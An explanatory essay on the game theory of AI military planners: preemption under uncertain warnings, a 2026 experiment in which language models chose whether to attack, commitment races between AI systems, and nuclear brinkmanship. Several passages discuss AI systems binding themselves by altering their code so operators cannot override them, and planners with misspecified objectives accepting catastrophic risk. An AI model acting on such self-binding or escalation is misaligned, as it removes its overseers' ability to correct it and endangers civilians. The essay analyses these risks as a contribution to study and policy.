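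Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance on a tense day that B has launched an attack. A's sensors detect 99 percent of real attacks and give a false alarm on 1 percent of days without one. If the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is 0.00495 / (0.00495 + 0.00995), or about 33 percent. A planner in the original assurance game should wait, because its threshold for striking is 50 percent. A planner with a surprise payoff of 3.8 should strike, even though the alarm is twice as likely to be false as true.

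A second, independent set of sensors with the same error rates would nearly settle whether B was attacking. If it detected an attack, the probability would rise to 98 percent. If it detected nothing, the probability would fall to 0.5 percent. Checking would therefore prevent 99 of every 100 mistaken strikes, but only if A could wait for the result. If B's missiles would destroy A's forces before the second reading arrived, A would have to decide while the probability of an attack was still 33 percent.

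Faster planners could let a rival prepare and launch an attack more quickly, leaving less time to check whether one is coming. They could also analyze sensor data faster, as Horowitz's argument about early detection implies, but they can't make a satellite pass overhead sooner or bring a distant aircraft within radar range. The danger grows if attacks speed up more than the arrival of independent evidence does.

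Two warning systems can also make each other worse. If A fears an attack more, it sets its system to respond to weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken strike on B more likely. B then has reason to make its own system more sensitive. Schelling finds that these adjustments settle only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than 1, the same kind of condition as in Richardson's arms race model. Even when they settle, both sides are worse off than they would be with less sensitive systems. If the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems, they might do best with no warning system.

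Schelling doubted that states could enforce an agreement to reduce sensitivity, because outsiders cannot see a setting such as how long to wait for confirmation. He suggested that a richer state might instead pay to improve its rival's warning system. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 magazine article, he called for forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when a warning came. A force that can survive an attack and retaliate makes it less urgent to act on an uncertain alarm.

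### Language models choosing whether to attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (May 2026), the political scientist Maxim Chupilkin tested how language models behave in a simple game of attack and restraint. He used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each game, copies of a single model played every side.

In each period, the agents chose simultaneously between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. From best to worst, they were attacking a passive rival, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. The games could last up to ten periods, but in the baseline version the agents knew only that the number was unknown.

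Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. One version added a third agent, another told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and another let them post public messages. He ran each version 20 times with each model, for a total of 320 games.

| Version | Games ending in war | Wars starting in period 1 | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 51 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
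| Three agents | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| Ten periods, known in advance | 100% | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 7 of 34 |

The differences between models were larger than most of the differences between versions of the game. In the baseline, war broke out in 19 of GPT-5's 20 games, 18 of Gemini's, 15 of GPT-5 Mini's and none of Sonnet's. Sonnet's games ended in war 30 percent of the time in the version with three agents and every time in the version with a known ending.

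Because the agents know when the game ends, they can use backward induction, which means working out the last move first. In period 10 there is no future cooperation left to protect, so both sides should attack. Restraint in period 9 then gains them nothing, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Many agents wrote out this reasoning. In the baseline, GPT-5 explained its choice more defensively, writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", while Sonnet wrote that doing nothing would signal cooperation. Chupilkin cautions that such statements are generated text and do not directly show how the model made its choice.

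The experiment tests temptation as well as fear. Because the prompt ranks attacking a passive rival highest, a model might attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Within a single period, this is the prisoner's dilemma, not the assurance game. Over many periods it could be either, because the prompt doesn't say whether payoffs add up across periods. If they do, Sonnet's restraint makes sense, since a long peace can be worth more than one successful attack; otherwise, GPT-5 was right to attack. A version that ranked mutual restraint first would isolate fear, but none of Chupilkin's four versions does this.

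The agents' records also contained only their own past moves and reasoning, although they could infer that nobody had attacked if the game was still going. Nearly all the baseline wars began before there was any history to consider. The results therefore provide evidence about opening suspicion, but little evidence about how a rivalry develops. Simulated crises such as Kenneth Payne's, in which rival language models respond to each other over many turns, are better suited to that question.

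Wars in the first period fell from 51 in the baseline to 33 in the version with public messages, even though, by Chupilkin's account, agents couldn't read each other's messages until the following period. The reduction must have come from the prospect of communicating or from the change in the prompt. In one later exchange, a GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce an attack one turn in advance, which would have removed the advantage of surprise. But hardly any wars began after the first period in either version, so the experiment can't show whether such proposals prevent wars.

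Chupilkin presents the study as a way to explore theories and does not claim that real states would behave like this. The added agent and the message channel changed the overall rate of war by more than chance would easily explain. But each model played only 20 games per version, so a difference of 5 percentage points for one model, such as GPT-5's between the baseline and the version with messages, is a difference of one game.

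### Why preemptive wars have been rare

The historical record is a serious objection to these models. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, argues that preemptive wars almost never happen. One familiar candidate for a preemptive war is the First World War, which Jervis attributed partly to the continental powers' belief that striking first would bring a major advantage. If mutual fear easily led to attack, the crises of the past two centuries should have produced many more examples.

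Fearon's bargaining model offers one explanation. Let p be A's chance of winning if neither side gains from striking first, and cA and cB the two sides' costs of fighting. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, and being struck first lowers it by f, A will accept no less than p + f − cA, and B will let A have no more than p − f + cB. The bargaining range shrinks by 2f, and disappears if 2f is greater than the combined costs. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, this would require A to win more than 60 percent of the time if it struck first and less than 40 percent if B did. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to outweigh the costs of war, though smaller ones still narrow the range and can contribute to wars that begin for other reasons.

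This explanation applies to AI planners only if their objectives include the costs. If leaving out casualties cut each side's costs to 0.01, an f just above 0.01 would eliminate every peaceful settlement. A planner that fully counted its country's losses would have about as much reason for restraint as a human government, and perhaps more if it estimated those losses better.

Leaders may also hold back because they think it is wrong to start a war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* concludes that a strong moral aversion to initiating war was probably the main reason the United States didn't attack while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Attacking then would have been preventive war, but the same aversion could restrain a leader who feared an imminent attack. An optimizing planner would lack this aversion unless its designers included it in the objective or imposed it as a rule.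 An advisory planner might leave the leader's scruples intact, unless the leader trusted its estimate of the danger so much that attacking began to look like self-defense.

Reiter's finding is also about how often preemption causes wars, not how often a frightened state with a large first-strike advantage would attack. Few states may have been in that position. If AI made surprise attacks more effective or made it harder to wait for confirmation, past crises would be a less reliable guide.

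Speed could also matter because it fits more decisions, each with some risk of error, into the same time. Schelling analyzes a version of his game in which the players take turns, with some chance of a mistaken attack at each turn. If B has a 1 percent chance of error at each of its next 19 turns, the total chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17 percent. That is just over the 1/6 threshold in the game with a surprise payoff of 3.8, so A should strike at once. Human governments might face 19 such decisions over several weeks, while fast planners might face them in an afternoon. But if the risk of error depends on the length of the crisis rather than the number of decisions, fitting more turns into an afternoon doesn't increase it.

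## Racing to make the first binding commitment

In mutual preemption, each side attacks because it fears an attack. Even when neither side fears an attack, a crisis can end in disaster if each binds itself to hold out because it believes the other will then give way. The standard model of this danger is Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

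### Why it pays to move first in Chicken

Suppose A and B have both sent troops to the only bridge in the disputed borderland. Each can yield by withdrawing or hold firm by staying.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A holds firm** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Each side wants to do the opposite of what its rival does. Holding firm brings 3 instead of 2 if the rival yields, but −10 instead of 1 if the rival also holds firm. The game therefore has one equilibrium in which A wins the bridge and another in which B does, and the payoffs favor neither side.

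Now suppose A moves first and blows up the road behind its own troops, so that they can't withdraw. B sees the explosion. B can now get 1 by yielding or −10 by holding firm, so it yields, and A gets 3 because it destroyed its own option to withdraw.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with observing that this works only if the commitment is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it. If A could repair the road overnight, B might wait for the repair. B would also have no new reason to yield if it never heard about the road.

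If neither side can commit and both choose simultaneously, the game has a third equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random. Let h be the probability that B holds firm. Yielding brings A an average of 2(1 − h) + h, or 2 − h. Holding firm brings 3(1 − h) − 10h, or 3 − 13h. The two are equal when h is 1/12, and the same calculation applies to B. Each side therefore holds firm with probability 1/12, and both hold firm in 1 game in 144. Each gets about 1.92 on average.

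Fights are rare in this equilibrium because both sides lose so much in them. If each side lost 1 in a fight instead of 10, each would hold firm a third of the time, and 1 game in 9 would end in a fight. But a side that can commit first gets 3 for certain and leaves its rival with 1, so each has a reason to commit before the other.

### Kokotajlo's argument

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), argues that this hurry could be disastrous for advanced AI systems. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. An optimizing planner fits this description unless its objective gives weight to the past, for example by rewarding it for punishing aggressors.

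He starts from the claim that commitments are advantageous. He calls such agents both "bullies" and "cowards" because they make a threat whenever they expect it to work, and give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. B withdraws from the bridge because 1 is better than −10, and does not care that A blew up the road to extort the concession.

A planner gains more by committing earlier. Binding itself to hold firm could have helped B before A committed, but once B has seen A's commitment, doing so would only guarantee a fight.

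A side that commits earlier knows less about its rival and about the consequences of its own commitment. Kokotajlo expects agents to take this into account, but he thinks the race will still push them to commit sooner than is good for them collectively. Two planners might both prefer to study each other for a week before committing, but each could gain by committing on the sixth day, which gives the other a reason to commit on the fifth.

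Commitments made in ignorance of each other can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains from a deal. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

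The difference can be large. Suppose that no deal is worth 0 to both sides, that A wants the whole strip of borderland, and that B can use only half of it. The Nash solution gives each side half. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A two-thirds and B one-third, because each then has two-thirds of the most it could use. If A has bound itself to accept no less than two-thirds and B no less than half, their demands add up to 7/6 of the strip and no deal can satisfy both, even though each may have chosen its rule in good faith years before they met.

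Kokotajlo gives three reasons why AI systems might carry out ruinous threats even though people seldom do. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI system can do it by altering its code. An AI system may also be harder to retaliate against, and it may care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. He says he holds these claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is a big one.

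### A race without messages

Kokotajlo's "first" refers to how much each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not to clock time.

Suppose B has stolen a copy of A's software. A's planner has made no commitment and plans to choose the best response after seeing what B does. B runs the copy, finds that A yields to a firm rival, and holds firm. A has lost the bridge before either side has sent a message. If A's software had contained a rule to hold firm whatever happened, B would have discovered this by running the copy and would have yielded.

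B may not even need a copy of A's planner if it can reason well about what such a planner would do. A's planner might then conclude that it is risky to think about B for too long, because the more it learns about B's firmness, the more reason it has to yield, and B can predict this. A's planner would do better to fix its policy before it learns how firm B is. If B's planner reaches the same conclusion, both may have bound themselves to hold firm before any diplomats talk.

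Some decision theorists think that advanced AI systems would get the benefits of commitment by being *updateless*. An updateless agent uses its initial beliefs to choose a policy for everything it might later learn. It then follows that policy, even in situations where a different action would bring a better result.

For example, suppose B may seize one of A's border posts. A loses 4 units if it lets B keep the post and 9 in total if it fights to recover it, so once B has seized the post, an ordinary optimizer lets B keep it. But suppose there is a 90 percent chance that B can predict A's response and will seize the post only if A would let it go, and a 10 percent chance that B will seize it regardless. A policy of letting go then loses A 4 every time, while a policy of fighting loses it 0.9 on average, because B seizes the post only one time in ten. An updateless planner therefore fights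 if B seizes the post, even though by then it loses 5 more by fighting than by letting go. It doesn't need a separate way to commit itself, such as blowing up roads, because the way it makes decisions already commits it to fighting.

Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once. Agents therefore have a strong incentive to do it early, when their beliefs may be poor. If the true chance that B would seize the post regardless is 60 percent, a policy of fighting loses 5.4 on average, more than giving up the post would. A planner that fixed its policy using the 10 percent estimate would still go to war over the post.

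### Commitments that may not hold

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that a player who can commit first, including to a random choice with fixed odds, does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both players choose simultaneously. The proof assumes that the commitment holds and that the other player responds with its own best action. Real commitments often fail because troops desert or governments back down.

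Unreliable commitments can be dangerous because both sides may find them worth attempting. Suppose sides A and B in Chicken can each try to bind themselves, each attempt succeeds with probability s, and a side that fails is free to yield. A's attempt matters only if it succeeds, in which case A gains 1 if B has failed (3 instead of 2) and loses 11 if B has also succeeded (−10 instead of 1). Trying is therefore worthwhile against a rival that is also trying only if s is below 1/12. If s is 5 percent, both sides try, and both succeed in 1 crisis in 400, whereas if s is 50 percent, a side that expects its rival to try should not try itself.

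Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, reached a similar result in a richer model, in which each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down from its demand. Dutta (2011) writes in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that Crawford showed negotiations can break down in this model. If large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of a breakdown.

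The danger is greater when each side can also choose how much to demand. In 2008 the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen modeled negotiators who can try to commit before the talks begin but can't be sure of succeeding. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarizes their finding that it may be impossible to keep both sides from trying to commit to aggressive, incompatible demands.

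The borderland dispute shows why. War is again worth 0.4 to each side, so neither will accept less. Suppose each side can try to bind itself to demand 0.6, and that they split the land equally if both attempts fail. If B's attempt has failed, A gains 0.1 by succeeding. If B's attempt has succeeded, A can accept 0.4 or fight a war worth 0.4, so A loses nothing by being bound as well. Each side therefore expects to gain by trying unless the other is certain to succeed. A quarter of these disputes end in war if each attempt works half the time, and 81 percent do if each works 90 percent of the time.

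More modest demands would give each side something to lose. If both sides could demand only 0.55, trying to commit against a rival that was also trying would be worthwhile only if attempts succeeded less than half the time. Very weak commitments are also less dangerous. Tatur finds in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both sides' power to commit approaches zero, the outcome approaches a generalized form of the Nash bargaining solution.

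More parties can make agreement harder. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when every party has a veto, a wasteful equilibrium always exists. An efficient one exists only if commitments are likely enough to bind and there are few enough parties. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient, but states in a territorial dispute don't usually let a majority decide.

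People commit less aggressively than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 12 euros. A proposer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a responder. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to refuse anything below an amount she chose. A purely selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, but responders asked for about half. When both players could bind themselves simultaneously, both chose amounts close to half, and in the later rounds almost no money went to waste.

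Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this mainly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. An optimizing planner would have these motives only if its designers included them or it learned them from human examples. Splitting 12 euros equally is also an obvious compromise, but two states can disagree for decades about what an equal division of a disputed province would be.

In theory, the proposer in the same experiment is an exception to the rule that earlier commitments bring larger gains. Because she decides last how to divide whatever the responder hasn't claimed, she can never do better by committing in advance than by waiting to see the responder's demand and matching it. A planner that expects to make the final offer in a negotiation therefore has less reason to race to commit.

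### Commitments that the rival may misread

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player's view of the first move is even slightly unreliable. His result covers equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. Huck and Müller explain that these equilibria are the same as those of the game where both players move at once, provided the second player always has a single best response.

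In Chicken, this means that B can still win even though A moves first. Suppose B's satellites report A's move correctly 99 percent of the time. If B is completely sure that A will yield, it will treat a report that A has blown up the road as an error and hold firm. If A expects this, it does best to yield. This equilibrium would disappear if B could see A's move perfectly, because B would not hold firm once it knew A had committed. With unreliable satellites, there is also still an equilibrium in which A wins, so moving first no longer determines who wins.

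However, B should ignore the satellites only if it is almost certain beforehand that A has not committed. B should yield if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 12 chance (about 8 percent) that A has committed. Even if B initially put that chance at only 1 in 1,000, a report that A has committed, from satellites that are right 99 percent of the time, would raise it to about 9 percent, just enough to make B yield. Van Damme and Hurkens also object to Bagwell's focus on equilibria without random choice. Their *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) shows that his example always has another equilibrium, in which players do choose at random and the result is close to the first mover's best outcome when observation errors are rare.

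Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on economics students in Berlin. The first mover in each pair could choose an aggressive move, which paid her 4.80 marks if the second mover adapted to it, or a moderate one, which paid 3.20 if the second mover replied in kind. When the second mover received the wrong signal 1 percent of the time, 13 of 20 first movers chose the aggressive move in the first round and 19 of 20 did in the fifth. When signals were wrong 10 percent of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. The behavior of experienced players was thus much closer to van Damme and Hurkens's prediction than to Bagwell's.

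A small cost of observation can create the same problem as unreliable observation. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the second player must pay a little to observe the first move, the first player does no better than if the move were hidden. If B already knows what A will do in equilibrium, B won't pay to check, and A can't influence a rival that isn't looking. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, so two nearly perfect optimizers might gain less from it than two people would. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the second player can choose how precise a signal to buy. States also watch each other's armies for many other reasons, so the added cost of checking for a commitment may hardly matter.

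### Refusing to reward a commitment

A side can also make commitments against it unprofitable by sometimes refusing to give way. Suppose B has a policy of holding firm with probability r whenever it sees that A has committed. Committing then brings A an average of 3(1 − r) − 10r. When r is above 1/13, this is less than the 2 A would get if both sides yielded. If A can predict that B will resist slightly more often than 1 time in 13, it has no reason to commit.

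If A commits anyway, B gets an average of about 0.15 under this policy, instead of the 1 it would get by always yielding. B still gains from the policy overall if fewer than about 54 percent of its rivals would commit regardless. This assumes that the other rivals can predict B's policy, and that they would exploit B if they could but agree to share the bridge if they couldn't.

A policy of resisting exploitation answers the claim that commitments are always advantageous against an optimizer, but it doesn't end the race. Once A has committed, resisting is worse for B than yielding, so B must already have bound itself to resist or be updateless. A must also learn about B's policy before committing, so B has the same reason to hurry as A. Both sides also have to agree on what counts as exploitation, which the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example failed to do.

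### Whether greater intelligence would end the race

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post published in April 2025, argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) has no need to hurry to commit before its rival. The post mainly concerns superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that bargain by simulating each other. It argues that an agent can refuse to look at its rival's commitment until it has made its own, so it can take as long as it likes to choose a sensible one. Its rival knows this, and so has no reason to make a threat that the agent won't see until it is too late to give in.

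Both agents still have to guess what the other will demand. The post proposes penalties that grow with the size of the disagreement, so that a small misjudgment does little damage. Suppose each side demands 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. The losses become severe if the guesses are further off. If both demand 60 percent, each ends up with 20, and if both demand two-thirds, nothing is left.

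Four days after publishing the post, its author added that the argument had a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rival that had committed without knowing about the exception. The agent seems to lose nothing by doing this, because a rival that doesn't know about the exception can't be taking advantage of it. If agents do add such exceptions, those that commit blindly to extreme demands will win after all. The author now claims only that the scheme could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

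A commenter on the post suggests a different defense. Refusing extreme demands can discourage rivals from making themselves immovable, even though it can't influence one that already has. If agents often bind themselves this way to exploit others, everyone will learn to suspect and refuse immovable rivals. The author thinks this explanation may be better, though it requires even fairly simple agents to anticipate how more sophisticated ones will respond.

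Researchers have a similar dispute about updatelessness. Martín Soto, a researcher, argues in the 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that it doesn't guarantee cooperation. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent should never need to fear information, because it can learn anything it likes and then do whatever its earlier self would have wanted in that situation.

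Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn, but it is hard to decide which information should change its actions. In the border post example, A's planner could adopt a policy of fighting unless it receives evidence that B would have seized the post regardless. This would avoid some pointless wars, but it would also encourage every rival to look reckless. Whether the exception is worth having depends on A's initial beliefs about its rivals. Two updateless planners with different initial beliefs may choose policies that clash.

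Another commenter proposes a compromise in which an agent acts on whatever it works out by thinking but is updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto replies that this is safe only if other agents do the same, because a rival that commits before thinking things through could exploit an agent that keeps thinking. He still thinks it very likely that most deliberation is safe in practice.

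Soto also doubts that the problem gets easier as agents become more intelligent. A Go program that improves will beat humans more easily, but it will find a copy of itself just as hard to beat. Smarter agents can find better ways both to coordinate and to take a little more than their share. Nobody in this debate has tested the claims on actual AI systems, and the disagreement is largely about what very advanced agents would believe about each other before they met.

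Military planners differ from these imagined superintelligences in ways that mostly make the 2025 post's solution harder to use. A planner can't put off looking at its rival until it has made up its mind, because watching the rival is part of its job. It also can't easily respond to a small disagreement by destroying only 1 percent of a rival's gains, which might be possible with sanctions but not in a battle for the bridge.

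### Binding a planner that its operators can edit

A planner may be able to bind itself by altering its code, as Kokotajlo points out, but its operators can reverse the change. Before a crisis, A's government would like B to believe that its planner will never yield. But if both armies are at the bridge and B isn't moving, A's government would rather yield and get 1 than hold firm and get −10. It can edit the planner, replace it or, if the planner only gives advice, ignore it. B will therefore give less weight to the planner's promises than to what A's government will want when the time comes.

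To be convincing, the commitment has to bind the people in charge. They could destroy their own line of retreat, stake their political survival on not giving way, or hand the decision to a machine they can't stop, as in schemes for automated nuclear retaliation. Horowitz observes that leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, which suggests that few would hand the decision to a machine. If nobody can edit a planner, nobody can correct it if its designers made a mistake or its sensors fail.

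A commitment that operators can undo with some delay may still be worth something. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that last for a random length of time. Both sides start by committing to incompatible offers, wait until one side's commitment lapses, and then agree. If A's and B's operators each have a 10 percent chance per day of overriding their planner, the standoff lasts about five days on average. If the chance is 1 percent, it lasts about 50. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual terms become, so planners that are easy to override should have less to gain from racing. In a military crisis, however, fighting might break out while both sides are waiting.

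A government could also commit indirectly, by handing negotiations to a planner with an uncompromising objective. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which players in a bargaining game could send delegates. Either side benefited from sending a delegate when the other side could see the delegate's incentives. A planner that gets credit only for holding the whole strip would be a strong delegate for A if B knew its objective and A couldn't dismiss it. If both sides sent such a planner, the two planners could not agree on any division of the strip.

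B would have a hard time verifying A's commitment. A could show B's experts a planner that never yields, but they would have to confirm that A was using that version, that no official could override it, and that A had no second planner in reserve. The inspection might also reveal A's war plans or a weakness that B could exploit. For example, B could send 999 soldiers across the river if it learned that the planner holds firm only against more than 1,000.

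A might therefore prefer to keep its commitment secret, but B can't be deterred by a commitment it doesn't know about. If B still holds firm in 1 game out of 12, A gets 3 in the other 11 games and −10 in that one. The average is about 1.92, the same as A would have got without committing. If B expects A to yield, B will hold firm and both will get −10. Revealing the commitment during the crisis helps only if B is still free to respond.

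B should yield if it thinks the chance that A will hold firm is above 1/12, so A doesn't have to prove that it is certain to do so. Just claiming to be bound won't persuade B that the chance is that high. But a government that can't or won't bind itself completely may be able to do something that visibly creates a smaller risk of disaster.

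## Brinkmanship and the shared risk of disaster

Suppose the two states disputing the borderland both have nuclear weapons. An optimizing planner would not start a nuclear war over the strip, because retaliation would destroy its own side. The rival's planner can work this out, so a plain threat to start one should achieve nothing. Schelling proposed a way around this, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A does something short of nuclear war, such as sending armed patrols into the strip, that could lead to one even though neither side wants it. A keeps doing this until B gives way, so B has to decide whether the strip is worth the risk.

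In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, the political scientists Pauly and McDermott retell Schelling's analogy of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since jumping would kill them both. But either can step closer to the edge or stand on one foot on loose gravel, and the other may give in before somebody slips.

Pressure of this kind is brinkmanship, and the side applying it need not be bold. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, explains that states may hate raising the risk and still raise it because they hate backing down even more. He cites Marc Trachtenberg's conclusions that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 believed nuclear war could come without either side making a cold-blooded decision to start one, and that they accepted some risk of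 it and deliberately used that risk to influence the Soviet Union.

### The greatest risk worth running

Let winning the dispute be worth w to a side and giving way be worth l, and let a disaster cost it D, so that its payoff in a disaster is −D. Suppose the side can win by standing firm, but only if it runs a risk r of disaster. Standing firm then brings (1 − r)w − rD on average. This is at least as good as giving way when

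r ≤ (w − l)/(w + D)

The expression on the right is a side's resolve, the greatest risk worth running. If l = 0 and D = 20, a side's resolve is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, when winning is worth 1 to it, and 4/24, or about 16.7 percent, when winning is worth 4.

If giving way would also leave the second side worse off by 2, perhaps because other rivals would then make demands, l is −2 and that side's resolve rises to 25 percent. A worse disaster lowers resolve. With l back at 0 and D at 40, the same side's resolve would be only about 9 percent.

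A planner gets w, l and D from its objective, so a badly written objective can make it far more resolute than its government. Suppose the objective leaves out most civilian deaths and counts the disaster as a loss of 4 instead of 20. The planner would run a 50 percent risk for a prize worth 4. The government would value that gamble at 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 20 = −8.

Rivals that knew about this objective would often give way, which might make the planner look successful. Powell finds a similar trade-off in missile defense, which also lowers the expected harm from a disaster to the side that has it. Defenses would make a weaker nuclear state somewhat more likely to back down in a crisis with the United States. But unless they were extremely effective, they would probably also raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. The risk would rise even if American leaders judged the defenses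 correctly, because a better-protected country presses its interests harder.

### Why hidden resolve leads to real danger

Powell finds that there is no crisis if both sides know who is more resolute. Suppose winning is worth 1 to A and 4 to B, and both planners know this. B will always push further than A is willing to. A could raise the risk to 4 percent before giving up, but its average payoff would be −0.8, compared with 0 for giving up at once, so A never starts a crisis. The outcome is the same if neither side knows the other's exact resolve, as long as both know whose is greater.

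Crises arise when each side thinks it may be more resolute than the other. Suppose winning is worth 4 to A. A doesn't know whether winning is worth 1 to B, which would give B a resolve of 4.8 percent, or 6, which would raise it to about 23 percent. A can send patrols that create a 6 percent risk of disaster unless B gives way at once. If B stands firm and nothing goes wrong, A will withdraw.

If winning is worth only 1 to B, B gives way, because even a certain victory would not justify a 6 percent risk of disaster. A then gets 4. If winning is worth 6 to B, B stands firm, and A gets −1.2 on average (6 percent of −20). A therefore expects to gain from sending the patrols if it thinks there is more than a 23 percent chance that B has the smaller stake. If A puts that chance at 50 percent, it gains 1.4 on average and accepts a 3 percent chance of disaster. If A had known B's stake, it would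 have made its demand only of a rival that would give way, and there would have been no risk of disaster.

B can persuade A of its resolve by standing firm while the risk of disaster is real. As in Fearon's bargaining model, just announcing that resolve isn't enough.

Planners that estimate each other well should have fewer of these crises. If A estimates from its intelligence that there is only a 10 percent chance that B has the smaller stake, A won't send the patrols. If the true chance is 10 percent but A's planner estimates 50 percent, A will send them. A then loses 0.68 on average, and the chance of disaster is 5.4 percent.

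Good intelligence on one side may not be enough. Suppose A knows that winning is worth only 1 to B, but B suspects that A is bluffing with unarmed patrols. If B puts the chance of a bluff above about 21 percent, the risk it thinks it faces falls below its resolve and it stands firm. If the patrols are armed, both sides are running a 6 percent risk, which is more than B would knowingly accept.

A planner can also take on a much larger total risk than it would have accepted at the start, because an optimizer ignores dangers it has already survived. If winning is worth 1 to A, it should refuse a single gamble with a 16.7 percent chance of disaster. But it would accept a 3 percent risk if it was confident that B would give way immediately afterward. If A is wrong about B six times in a row, the total risk is 1 − 0.97⁶, or 16.7 percent. A well-designed planner would lower its estimate of B's willingness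 to yield each time B stood firm.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a historical case of a computer misjudging a rival. VRYAN, a Soviet program, assessed the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness. According to the paper, the resulting bias contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. More computing power would not have corrected this bias, because it came from the operators' choice of data.

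Standard accounts of brinkmanship leave out the balance of military strength. In a later model by Powell, a challenger chooses how much military power to use, and using more power creates more risk. The more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less power the challenger uses. A planner that underestimates a defender's resolve might therefore start a crisis it should have avoided and send too large a force.

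### Where the chance comes from

All of these calculations assume that a crisis can escape both sides' control, but two planners that always optimize never choose mutual ruin. Schelling wrote that the uncertain element "must come from somewhere outside of the threatener's control". According to Pauly and McDermott, Powell objected in 1985 that even this kind of threat depends on somebody committing a particular irrational act. If that act is implausible, the threat creates no real risk of disaster.

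Accidents are the most familiar source of shared risk in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to intercept it carried nuclear-tipped missiles under standard alert procedures. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Kenneth Payne's simulated crises between language models also include random accidents.

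An accident doesn't start a nuclear war by itself. Suppose one of A's missiles malfunctions and destroys a base in B. If B's planner correctly identifies this as an accident and predicts that retaliating would bring a larger attack, its best response is not to retaliate. Pauly and McDermott compare such an event to a climber's fall onto a ledge, where she can still decide what to do next. Between two optimizers, the greatest danger from an accident is that the victim mistakes it for the start of an attack and strikes preemptively.

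A planner can use subordinate systems to create many chances for an accident. Suppose that A's drones meet B's 500 times a day, and that each encounter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off fighting that ends in disaster. After ten days, the total risk is about 4.9 percent, just above the resolve of a side for which winning is worth 1. A could double the daily risk by doubling the number of drones. In practice, neither planner would know the risk per encounter with any confidence, and if it were ten times higher than estimated, a threat meant to be cautious would be reckless.

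A government can also delegate launch authority to people who might use it when the government itself would not. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances. Delegation makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, but a local commander might then fire without orders.

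A lottery would be the purest source of chance. Schelling devotes a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to promises and threats with a random element. A could announce that if B is still in the strip at noon, a computer will draw a number from 1 to 100 and launch a missile if it is 5 or lower.

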